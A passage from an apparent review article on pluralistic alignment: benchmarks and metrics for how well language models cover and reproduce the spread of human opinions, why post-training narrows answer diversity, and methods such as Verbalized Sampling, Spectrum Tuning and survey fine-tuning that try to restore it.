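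The wording of the request can even change which model looks best. Wedgwood and colleagues gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, with three ways of mentioning a country. The table shows the average distance from the answers of people in that country, where lower is better:

| | "The user is from this country" | "Answer as a person from this country" | "Predict how a person from this country would answer" |
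|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.324 | 0.297 | 0.283 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human answers with the first two wordings and was furthest from them with the third. GPT-5.4 improved by 0.066 from the first wording to the third, more than the difference between the best and worst models under any single wording. Refusals and hedged answers also complicate the ranking. With the third wording, Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the questions and GPT-5.4 to 97%, so their averages cover different sets of questions.

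## Testing spread in free text

Unlike a multiple-choice question, free text has no fixed options to count. If one model writes "Time is a river that carries us along" and another writes "Time flows like water to the sea", a researcher has to decide whether to count these as one idea or two. Any share, entropy or distance calculated afterwards depends on that decision.

Spread in free text can also mean two things. A single answer can cover the views that people hold, as Overton pluralism requires, or many answers, from one model or several, can differ from one another. A model that gives everyone the same balanced essay has the first kind of spread but not the second. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that post-training moves models in this direction. They attribute most of the apparent loss of diversity to models leaving out irrelevant and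 unhelpful text and writing longer answers that each combine the content of several base-model answers.

### Deciding when two texts say the same thing

The method that takes the least work is to compare the texts' embeddings by cosine similarity, as in semantic similarity rating, but similarity also reflects topic, length and style. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 43 models. Pairs of answers to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of 0.11. Pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72. A similarity of 0.7 may therefore show little more than that two texts answer the same prompt.

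Clustering software groups texts whose embeddings are close together, but the number of groups depends on the method. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied three clustering methods to the same 2,150 metaphors about time, they got 42, 5 and 4 clusters.

In an entailment check, a model estimates whether one text implies another, and the result depends on the direction. "Ban all cars from the city centre" implies "Reduce traffic in the city centre", but not vice versa. A one-way check could therefore count an answer proposing a ban as covering the moderate view. Requiring implication in both directions prevents this, but it can also treat two versions of the same view as different if one includes an extra detail.

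Researchers can also give both texts to a judge model to decide whether they match. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) had two people check 100 of their judge's decisions. The judge agreed with them 80% of the time, and most of its errors were lenient, matching subtly different opinions on the same topic. If the judge had accepted half of the pairs and all 20 errors were lenient, 40% of its accepted matches would be wrong. The researchers argue that this leniency doesn't affect comparisons between models because it applies to all of them. That is true only if every model's answers are equally easy to mistake for a match, and vague answers may be easier.

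A broad statement can also match several human views at once. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) prevents this with one-to-one matching. The software pairs two texts only if each is the other's best match and their similarity exceeds a threshold, then removes both before looking for the next pair. It also masks common words from the prompt, which would otherwise make unrelated views look alike.

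### Coverage and validity

Let W be the set of views that people hold on a question, and A the set of views in a model's answer. Two scores describe how well the sets match:

coverage = |A ∩ W| / |W|

validity = |A ∩ W| / |A|

Coverage is the share of people's views that the model's answer includes. Validity is the share of the answer's views that people hold. Mundada and colleagues call these recall and precision, the terms used in information retrieval. Both measures are necessary because a model that listed 20 positions, including all five that people hold, would have 100% coverage but only 25% validity.

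Coverage treats a view held by 2% of people like one held by 60%. A weighted version counts each view by the share of people who hold it. Even so, an answer can have perfect scores and still misstate how common the views are. In this invented example, 80% of parents want primary schools to keep homework, 15% want to make it optional, and 5% want to abolish it:

| Answer | Coverage | Weighted coverage | Validity | Total variation distance of stated shares |
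|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Parents are evenly divided between keeping homework, making it optional and abolishing it" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.47 |
| "About 80% of parents want to keep homework, and 20% want to make it optional" | 67% | 95% | 100% | 0.05 |

The answer that covers every view overstates support for abolition more than sixfold. The other answer omits a view but reflects public opinion much more accurately.

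### OvertonBench

Early tests of Overton pluralism used entailment checks or had evaluators choose which of two answers seemed more pluralistic. *Modular Pluralism* (2024), for example, used both human and GPT-4 evaluators for these comparisons. Such comparisons can rank answers, but they don't show how many of the views people hold are missing from an answer.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, instead asked people whether an answer represented them. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions. Fifteen are political, on subjects such as gun control and tariffs, and 45 concern values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. The researchers recruited 1,208 people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person did three things for each of three questions:

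1. They wrote their own opinion in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They rated how well answers from eight models represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
3. They voted on at least ten opinions written by other participants.

The researchers then grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as holding one view. This avoids comparing texts by machine. A model covers a view if the group's average rating of its answer is at least 4. The table shows the scores after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, with unadjusted reference points below:

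| | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 |
| Views covered by at least one of the eight models | 0.687 | 0.768 |
| Only one view per question | 0.169 | – |
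| Only the largest view per question | – | 0.524 |

Every model covered more than one view per question on average, but only DeepSeek V3 had a higher weighted score than an answer that satisfied just the largest group. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. The ranking also depended on the subject, with DeepSeek V3 having the highest coverage on everyday questions and the lowest on political ones.

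An answer can score low without leaving any views out. On gun control, seven of the eight models scored zero, so none of the six groups felt mostly represented by those models' answers. Someone who supports stricter laws may give a 3 to an answer that explains their position fairly and then explains the opposing one. The study has no scores for answers written by people, so it is unclear how close to 1 a good answer could get.

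The groups are also uncertain. People approved of 85% of the statements written by others in their own group, but also of 49% of those written by people outside it. Some groups were tiny. On diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of four views, but that view belonged to about one participant in 60, so the model's weighted coverage was 0.017. On conversion therapy, the models covered 15% to 38% of the 13 views, but the views they covered belonged to at least 82% of participants. Unweighted coverage can therefore depend heavily on whether the software puts a few unusual voters in groups of their own.

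Repeating the human study for each new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the political questions. They gave it each person's written opinion and ratings of the other seven answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the person's other ratings.

The reported rank correlation between the human scores and those from this automated version is 0.88. But that figure comes from replacing the human ratings of only one model at a time, while the other seven models kept their human scores. If all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. The same caution applies to the automated scores for Grok 4 (0.348), GPT-5.1 (0.327) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.188).

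### Coverage of Reddit discussions

Mundada and colleagues built a dataset of human opinions, WildSCOPE, from about 1,200 Reddit threads in communities about economics, politics and personal conflicts. Their evaluation method, PLURALEVAL, splits the comments into single opinions, clusters those with the same meaning and summarises each cluster. A model then receives the original question with a request for, say, ten opinions in one response, and a judge model checks which clusters the response covers.

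The test measures which views a model can produce when prompted for a list. An ordinary user who asks "Was I wrong to skip my sister's wedding?" may get only one of those views.

Mundada and colleagues found that models covered fewer views when the prompt revealed what the user believed, because they left out opposing opinions. They also became worse at identifying which opinions were popular. In one test on personal conflicts, GPT-4.1 had to pick which of two opinions had received more votes. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included the user's belief. Evaluators who use only neutral prompts would miss these effects.

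### Training a model to cover more views

Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small models to include more views in each answer. Each answer lists views and then summarises them. The training score is higher when the answer covers more of the reference views, the listed views differ from each other, and the formatting is correct.

They evaluated the results with an entailment test on questions with at least five reference views. The table shows average scores, where higher is better:

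| | Prompt without a request for several views | Prompt with an explicit request | After training, without a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |

Training helped much more than asking for several views. Fu and colleagues also report good results with a GPT-5.4 judge and on OvertonBench. But their score has no direct penalty for low validity, so adding a distinct view that nobody holds doesn't lower a model's score. The reference views came from a dataset of machine-generated perspectives that people later reviewed. The entailment test therefore shows that the models learned to produce views like those in the dataset, which may differ from the views people would express themselves.

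### Whether many answers differ from one another

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on prompts that should have many good answers, including real user requests. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the scoring. People first labelled 1,100 pairs of answers to establish which count as different. The main score, distinct_k, is the number of different groups among k answers from the same model. A second score, for quality, assumes that a user asks for another answer with probability p after each one. If p is 0.8, only 13% of users reach the tenth answer, so variety matters most in the first few answers.

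The models produced significantly less variety than human writers, and larger models often produced less variety than smaller ones from the same family. Showing a model its earlier answers and asking for a new one increased variety.

Distinct_k ignores how often each idea appears. If eight of ten metaphors compare time to a river, one to a thief and one to a weaver, the score is 3. A 4–3–3 split gets the same score. The effective number of categories, calculated from entropy, is 1.9 for the first split and 3.0 for the second.

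*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, compared answers from the same model and from different models. In its best-known example, 25 models each answered "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times, and the researchers reported two main clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. They ran similar tests on prompts from real chatbot conversations. The average similarity between a model's answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-prompt pairs. The researchers concluded that models repeat themselves and that different models give similar answers, much as they agree on advice about personal dilemmas.

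Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined these results using 15 newer models and some of the original answers. A judge model labelled what each metaphor compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones they had, while weaving appeared in 13.6% and 3.3%. The answers therefore show one dominant idea with many rare alternatives, not two clusters. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

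Their second objection concerns the comparison group. The original study used answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the original result with pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt:

| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |
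| Different ideas, according to a judge model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to clustering | 61% | 32% |

Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same prompt. But the original pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the repetition is real.

The evidence for similarity across models is also hard to interpret. Among 1,250 answers to a prompt, the 50 most similar came from about eight models. That number would be one if no two models ever resembled each other, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Nobody has established what number to expect from 25 human groups or from models that are truly different.

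Embeddings can also make a change in wording look like a gain in ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers spread over almost three times as many dimensions of the embedding space. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The most common idea made up a smaller share of the answers the judge could classify, but the share of answers it couldn't classify roughly doubled.

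The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of human answers to the same prompts. "Time is a river" is an old and common metaphor, so people might also choose it most of the time. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), Majer and colleagues compare models with people on book reviews. They group the points that reviewers make into perspectives, then compare the models' reviews with equally large samples of human reviews that they had set aside. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), they measure both which perspectives the models include and how far the distributions differ. Equal sample sizes matter because a larger set of texts will usually contain more perspectives.

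### Scoring a change of perspective

Steerable pluralism requires a model to take a requested perspective. Measuring how much its answers change isn't enough, because they could change in the wrong way. Wu and Bodhwani therefore define success as fidelity to the requested perspective. If d is a distance between distributions, one way to score this is

progress = 1 − d(steered answers, human target) / d(default answers, human target)

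The progress score is 1 if the steered answers match the target perfectly, 0 if they are as far from it as the default answers, and negative if they are further away. In the GlobalOpinionQA example about sex between unmarried adults, naming Russia moved the model's probability of "morally unacceptable" by 73 points, but its error on that option grew from 30 points to 43, which gives a score of about −0.4.

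To apply the formula to free text, researchers have to sort the model's texts and the target group's texts into the same set of views. Suppose a user asks a model to assess car-free streets from the perspective of people with limited mobility. An answer about lost parking revenue would differ from the model's default answer, but it would represent that perspective only if people with limited mobility raised the same concern.

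### Who supplies and checks the views

Tests for missing views and repeated answers can't establish whether a model expresses each view as often as people hold it unless the researchers also know how common each view is in a defined population. The views researchers find also depend on who took part. OvertonBench had about 60 participants per question, so a view held by 2% of Americans would be missing from about 30% of samples that size. For the 45 everyday questions, a GPT model wrote the first eight statements that early participants voted on, so the model influenced how the researchers identified human views.

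WildSCOPE reflects the views of Reddit users who chose to comment, and Mundada and colleagues acknowledge that these users are not demographically representative. Reddit votes can't correct for the absence of people who don't use the site. Schaeffer and colleagues instead recruited writers online and collected a small set of answers to three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of them and didn't use them as a baseline. Comparing models against such answers would make the models look more human than they are.

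Wu and Bodhwani reviewed research available up to October 2026 and found four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria. All four used whole populations as the reference, and none separately tested coverage of the views held in different countries or demographic groups.

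## Why training narrows the spread, and attempts to restore it

Training a model to predict text tends to preserve the variety of answers in that text, while post-training tends to concentrate probability on the few answers that score highest. Researchers have tried to restore this variety by changing the model's settings, changing the prompts, or training the model further. Some of these methods bring a model's answers closer to the human distribution, while others mainly add variation.

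### Predicting text and maximising reward

When a base model learns from a text, its loss on each token is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training lowers the average loss. Suppose that 60% of texts continue a certain sentence with answer A and 40% with answer B. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average loss is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

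The loss is lowest when q is 0.6, where it equals 0.67 using natural logarithms. If the model instead gives A a probability of 98%, the loss rises to 1.58, because B still appears 40% of the time. Predicting text therefore preserves the variety of written text, which can differ from the variety of a population's answers.

In reinforcement learning, each answer earns a reward, and training raises the average reward. If a model answers A with probability q and B otherwise, its average reward is q r_A + (1 − q) r_B, where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. This is a straight line in q, so if A's reward is even slightly higher, the model maximises the average by answering A every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of raters who prefer one response to another by 51% to 49%. A model that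 maximises reward alone would never give the second response.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the model as it was before reward training. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, so training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where π(y) is the trained model's probability of answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best distribution is

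π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z. When this expression replaces the reward in the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel, leaving

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

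Now suppose that raters prefer A to B by 60% to 40%. Reward models usually assume that the log odds of preferring A equal the difference between the two rewards, which is log(60/40), or 0.41. The formula then gives

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × (60/40)^(1/β)

| Reference model's split between A and B | Trained model, β = 1 | Trained model, β = 0.5 | Trained model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
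| 50–50 | 60–40 | 69–31 | 98–2 |
| 80–20 | 86–14 | 90–10 | 99.6–0.4 |
| 20–80 | 27–73 | 36–64 | 94–6 |

If the reference model is evenly split, the trained model matches the raters exactly when β is 1. When β is 0.1, its odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with this penalty, every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But the remaining probability can be too small to matter. For example, a model that gives answer A 98% of the time and answer B 2% of the time would give only A in about 70% of tests with 20 runs each.

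### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the model virtually ignores minority preferences. They showed that the distortion, which earlier explanations had attributed to inaccurate reward models, remains even with a perfect one because the penalty carries over the reference model's biases. In every case in the table, raters prefer A by 60% to 40%, but with β = 1 the trained model's share for A ranges from 27% to 86%.

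*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that the penalty only opposes it. Both explanations fit the formula. A low β lets small differences in reward dominate, and a high β pulls the answers back towards the reference model's distribution. No single β works for every question. If the reference model is split 20–80, a β of about 0.23 gives 60–40, but if it is split 80–20, no β gives that result.

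Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus. The distribution that maximizes this new objective gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). In the example, that is a 60–40 split, whatever the reference model's split. They tested a version of this method on Llama-2-7B (2023) and OPT-1.3B (2022). The KL divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so most of the gap remained.

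Even a perfect result would match raters' preferences between responses, which can differ from the answers people would give. Someone who opposes a tax may still prefer a well-argued reply supporting it to a badly argued one opposing it.

### Raters' preference for typical text

Reward training can also narrow answers that are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this to typicality bias, a tendency of raters to prefer familiar, predictable text. They model the reward as an answer's true usefulness plus a bonus for how likely the reference model finds it:

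r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

With this reward, the best distribution becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. Suppose α is 0.57 and the reference model splits 60–40 between two equally good jokes. The trained model then splits 65–35 if β is 1 and 94–6 if β is 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and measured typicality with two base models. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero.

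Raters therefore scored typical responses as more helpful even when correctness was equal. But typical text may also be clearer or better organised, which would justify higher scores. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response, so the joke example is only an illustration. A direct test would train one model on the original ratings and another on ratings with the bias removed, then compare the spread of their answers.

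Using models as raters may not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges prefer text they find easy to predict. Its own experiments found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes its preferences as a judge.

### Narrowing before reward training

Much of the narrowing can happen before developers use any preference data. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Their diversity score, one minus the average embedding similarity between poems, was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after training on preferences. About 70% of the loss therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, and neither the reward derivation nor raters' bias in comparing responses explains that part.

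Some model families lose the most variety in supervised fine-tuning and others in preference training, according to earlier research reviewed by Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They also cite a study in which reinforcement learning made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on the variety of responses to general instructions.

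Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as text prediction, so other factors must cause the narrowing. One is the choice of examples. If all the example jokes have the same style, a model that predicts them accurately will write in that style. Another is the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers significantly reduce variety in stories and other free text, even at high temperatures.

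A third factor is the amount of training data. Skobelev and colleagues measure spread by the probability that two independent answers match, which is the sum of the squares of each answer's share. If people are split 50–50, two answers match half the time. Suppose half of the models trained on small samples learn a 70–30 split and the other half learn 30–70. The average across models is right, but within each model two answers match 58% of the time. Random errors in learning can therefore make every model's spread too narrow.

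A model trained on too little data can also give answers that are too varied, if it starts with nearly even probabilities and hasn't yet learned which answers are common. Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. In one language, the models trained on the least data were too varied, and most of the others were too narrow.

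They also proved that the matching probabilities of a model and its target differ by at most the square root of KL(p‖q), where p is the target distribution and q is the model's. A model that predicts human answers well enough must therefore have nearly the right spread. But a model can have the right spread and still predict the answers poorly, because the matching probability, like entropy, doesn't depend on which option receives which share.

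### Raising the temperature

If typicality bias were the only cause, raising the temperature to γ would undo the narrowing among equally good single-token answers. But this would restore the reference model's distribution, which may differ from the distribution of human answers.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* tests how closely a model's answers can match human answers when only the temperature is adjusted. The study used a post-trained Llama model with one billion parameters and the questions in OpinionQA. Before adjustment, the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.22. The best single temperature for all questions reduced it to 0.17, and choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11.

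Those choices relied on the human answers, so 0.11 is close to the best result possible with this method. The rest of the error remains because temperature can't change which options are more likely than others. If the model's most likely answer is unpopular with people, a higher temperature only brings the answers closer to an even split.

In longer text, a higher temperature can also introduce mistakes. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research in which temperature was only weakly related to readers' ratings of a text's novelty and more strongly related to incoherence. Raising the temperature therefore adds variation wherever the model gives some probability to other answers, but it brings the answers closer to the human distribution only where the model already ranks them correctly.

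### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized Sampling prompts a model for several responses, such as five, and the probability of each. Unlike asking for a verbalised distribution on a survey question, it requires the model to produce the options too. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most typical reply to "Tell me a joke" is a single well-known joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set.

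In their tests on poems, stories and jokes, the prompt raised embedding-based diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level from asking for one response at a time. For the Tulu model after preference training, it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One response at a time | List of responses | List with probabilities |
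|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, its coverage was 93% with a plain request for all the answers and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%.

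Only some of Zhang and colleagues' tests compare models' answers with human behaviour. In one, models simulated people being urged to donate to a charity. Verbalized Sampling brought the distribution of donations closer to that in real conversations, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on such conversations. But when the researchers asked models to name a US state, they compared the answers with how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. A close match there shows that the prompt recovers patterns from written text, but people asked to name a state might answer differently.

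Users can also adjust the variety by asking in the prompt only for responses below a certain probability. This is useful for brainstorming, but, as with temperature, a researcher needs human answers to know which setting is right. Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy or safety. The basic prompt lowered the quality of creative writing, though less in larger models, and variants with step-by-step reasoning or several turns avoided the drop.

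### Averaging demographic perspectives

Demographic Pluralism, the method that Wu and colleagues tested on GlobalOpinionQA, also leaves the model that answers the questions unchanged. It has four steps:

1. A model chooses the demographic attributes relevant to a question, such as religion or education, in addition to age and gender.
2. The software combines these attributes into groups, estimates each group's size from public statistics, and removes implausible combinations.
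3. A model writes a persona for each group and several different perspectives that its members might hold.
4. A model gives a distribution of answers for each perspective, and the software averages them within each group and then across groups.

The method reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance from human answers by 8% to 26% compared with Modular Pluralism. On questions for which Wu and colleagues could reconstruct the answers of individual groups, using several perspectives per group instead of one reduced the country-level distance for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.31 to 0.21. The distance for individual groups also fell, from 0.38 to 0.27, so the country-level improvement did not come only from errors cancelling out across groups.

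The average of different distributions always has at least as much entropy as the individual distributions have on average, so some extra spread is guaranteed. But the method's answers stayed concentrated on questions where most people agreed, which is evidence that it did more than add uncertainty everywhere.

Other results make it less certain that the method reproduces a real population. Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by size, although only weighting by size matches a population's makeup. Wu and colleagues found larger errors in the larger groups, which may explain this. They also read the token probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 60–40 split into 98–2. This setting may therefore have removed some of the spread that averaging restored.

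The method needs far more computation than asking a direct question because it uses about 32 groups per question and country. It can also reproduce a model's stereotypes, and the filter for implausible combinations may remove real minorities.

### Training on many varied answers

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) changed post-training itself in *Spectrum Tuning*. They collected more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, including survey responses, poems and random numbers. Each training example contains a task description followed by several answers in random order, often all from the same person. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it. It does best on the first answer by matching the whole distribution, and on later ones by adjusting to the answers it has already seen.

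They applied this to base models from three families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on datasets from sources not used in training. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distributions, where lower is better:

| | Base models | Standard instruction-tuned models | Spectrum-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 0.097 | 0.236 | 0.086 |
| Book preferences | 0.071 | 0.306 | 0.056 |
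| Personality questionnaire | 0.102 | 0.294 | 0.082 |
| All seven datasets | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

Spectrum Tuning matched or beat the base model in 20 of 21 comparisons. The gain was modest, but these scores count only the probability on valid answers. The base models put about half of their probability on invalid answers, compared with less than 10% for the Spectrum-tuned models.

The loss of spread is also reversible. Spectrum Tuning reached the same average divergence, 0.069, whether Sorensen and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned models or the base models. The test datasets were new and most contained human answers, so this is better evidence of restoring human distributions than a rise in diversity alone would be.

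The method also increased variety in open-ended tasks. When the researchers asked Gemma for 100 answers to each of 22 tasks without giving examples, the Spectrum-tuned version produced an average of 40.5 different valid answers, and the better of the other two versions produced 6.2.

Spectrum-tuned models perform about as well as base models on general tasks, but worse than standard assistants. They also often miss exact instructions such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best reply and matching a distribution may conflict so fundamentally that they need separate models.

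A training goal based on human responses doesn't necessarily preserve their spread. In *PolyAlign*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to keep features of their replies within the human range for each kind of conversation, by default the 10th to the 90th percentile. The training penalizes replies outside this range, even human-like ones, but a model that always matched the human median would receive no penalty. PolyAlign first uses supervised fine-tuning, balanced across kinds of conversation, and then preference training with this penalty. After the preference training, replies were less similar to the human distribution than before in all eight combinations of model and language.

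### Fine-tuning on survey answers

The most direct way to restore the spread is to train a model on people's survey answers. Skobelev and colleagues did this with four models of two to four billion parameters, using the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each training example was one person's answer to one question, with the person's demographic group in the prompt.

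One study divided the probability that two of a model's answers match by the same probability for people. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as concentrated as people's, and a higher ratio means they have too little spread. For example, a model that answers 98–2 where people answer 60–40 has a ratio of 1.85. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

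Fine-tuning on small datasets could make the spread worse. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to the human level, but its ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22 early on before recovering.

A similar experiment with computer programs shows that fine-tuning can also remove excess variety. Initially, two of the four models wrote more varied programs than humans do, and the other two wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four towards the human level. A method that only added variation would have moved the first two further from it.

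*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* tests whether such training carries over to new questions. Fine-tuning on 70% of the OpinionQA questions reduced the Wasserstein distance on unseen questions from 0.22 to 0.13, close to the 0.11 achieved by choosing the best temperature for each question. In another experiment, training on one topic almost always improved the match on other topics, with the largest gains between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions.

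The benefits depend on the model. Wu and colleagues used one published method to fine-tune four models on survey distributions, then tested them on new questions. The Jensen–Shannon distance for Mistral-7B fell from 0.33 with direct prompting to 0.22, the best score in the comparison. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.39 to 0.54.

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to surveys. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, the model trained on OpinionQA became less accurate on almost all of the general knowledge topics shown. A second version was trained on short answers to questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books. Its general knowledge scores improved, but it cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines. Its jokes had more varied openings than before, so they could have scored as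 an improvement on a measure of diversity alone. These results come from one small model, and training on very short answers may have taught the second version to stop early.

A model's answers can also become more human in their spread while losing information about individuals, as happened with the fine-tuned digital twins that Ahn and colleagues examined. Spectrum Tuning, which trains on several answers from the same person, avoided this loss in one test. Its models correctly predicted a person's answers to the World Values Survey from that person's earlier answers 42% to 44% of the time, compared with 39% to 41% for the standard instruction-tuned models.

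## Which traits should keep their human spread

Whether a model should reproduce the human spread depends on the trait and on what the model is doing. According to a survey that Wagner and Abend cite, about 10% of American adults think the Earth is flat and another 10% aren't sure. A model simulating survey respondents should reproduce those shares. A model answering a pupil's question should always say the Earth is round, and one marking geography tests should always mark "flat" wrong. A model writing a novel can make any character believe the Earth is flat, however common that belief is.

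A simulated population should keep the human spread on every trait, including false beliefs and unpleasant attitudes. A study of how rumours spread would give misleading results if nobody in the simulation were gullible. In their roadmap to pluralistic alignment, Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for simulating populations and testing surveys. They advise against it where developers need tight control of a model's behaviour, as in customer support.

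In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) ask which differences between two responses to an ordinary request a user would find meaningful. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" calls for the same answer every time, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers. "How many divisors does 196 have?" has one answer that can be reached by several methods. Riddles can differ in theme or tone, and advice can differ in perspective.

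The researchers asked 11 people whether the responses in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Judge models given the definition for each type of request correlated with the majority verdict at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for an embedding-based measure. These definitions specify what should vary, but not how often each answer should appear, such as whether Mexico should come up more often than Equatorial Guinea.

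### Facts on which part of the public is wrong

On factual questions, a model's answers should follow the evidence rather than the distribution of public belief. Wagner and Abend give two reasons. First, text is a biased sample of what people believe, because writers leave out the obvious. For example, language models tend to describe bananas as green, probably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Second, a well-designed survey corrects this bias, but its respondents can still be mistaken. Even if 10% of people believe the Earth is flat, the probability that it is flat isn't 10%.

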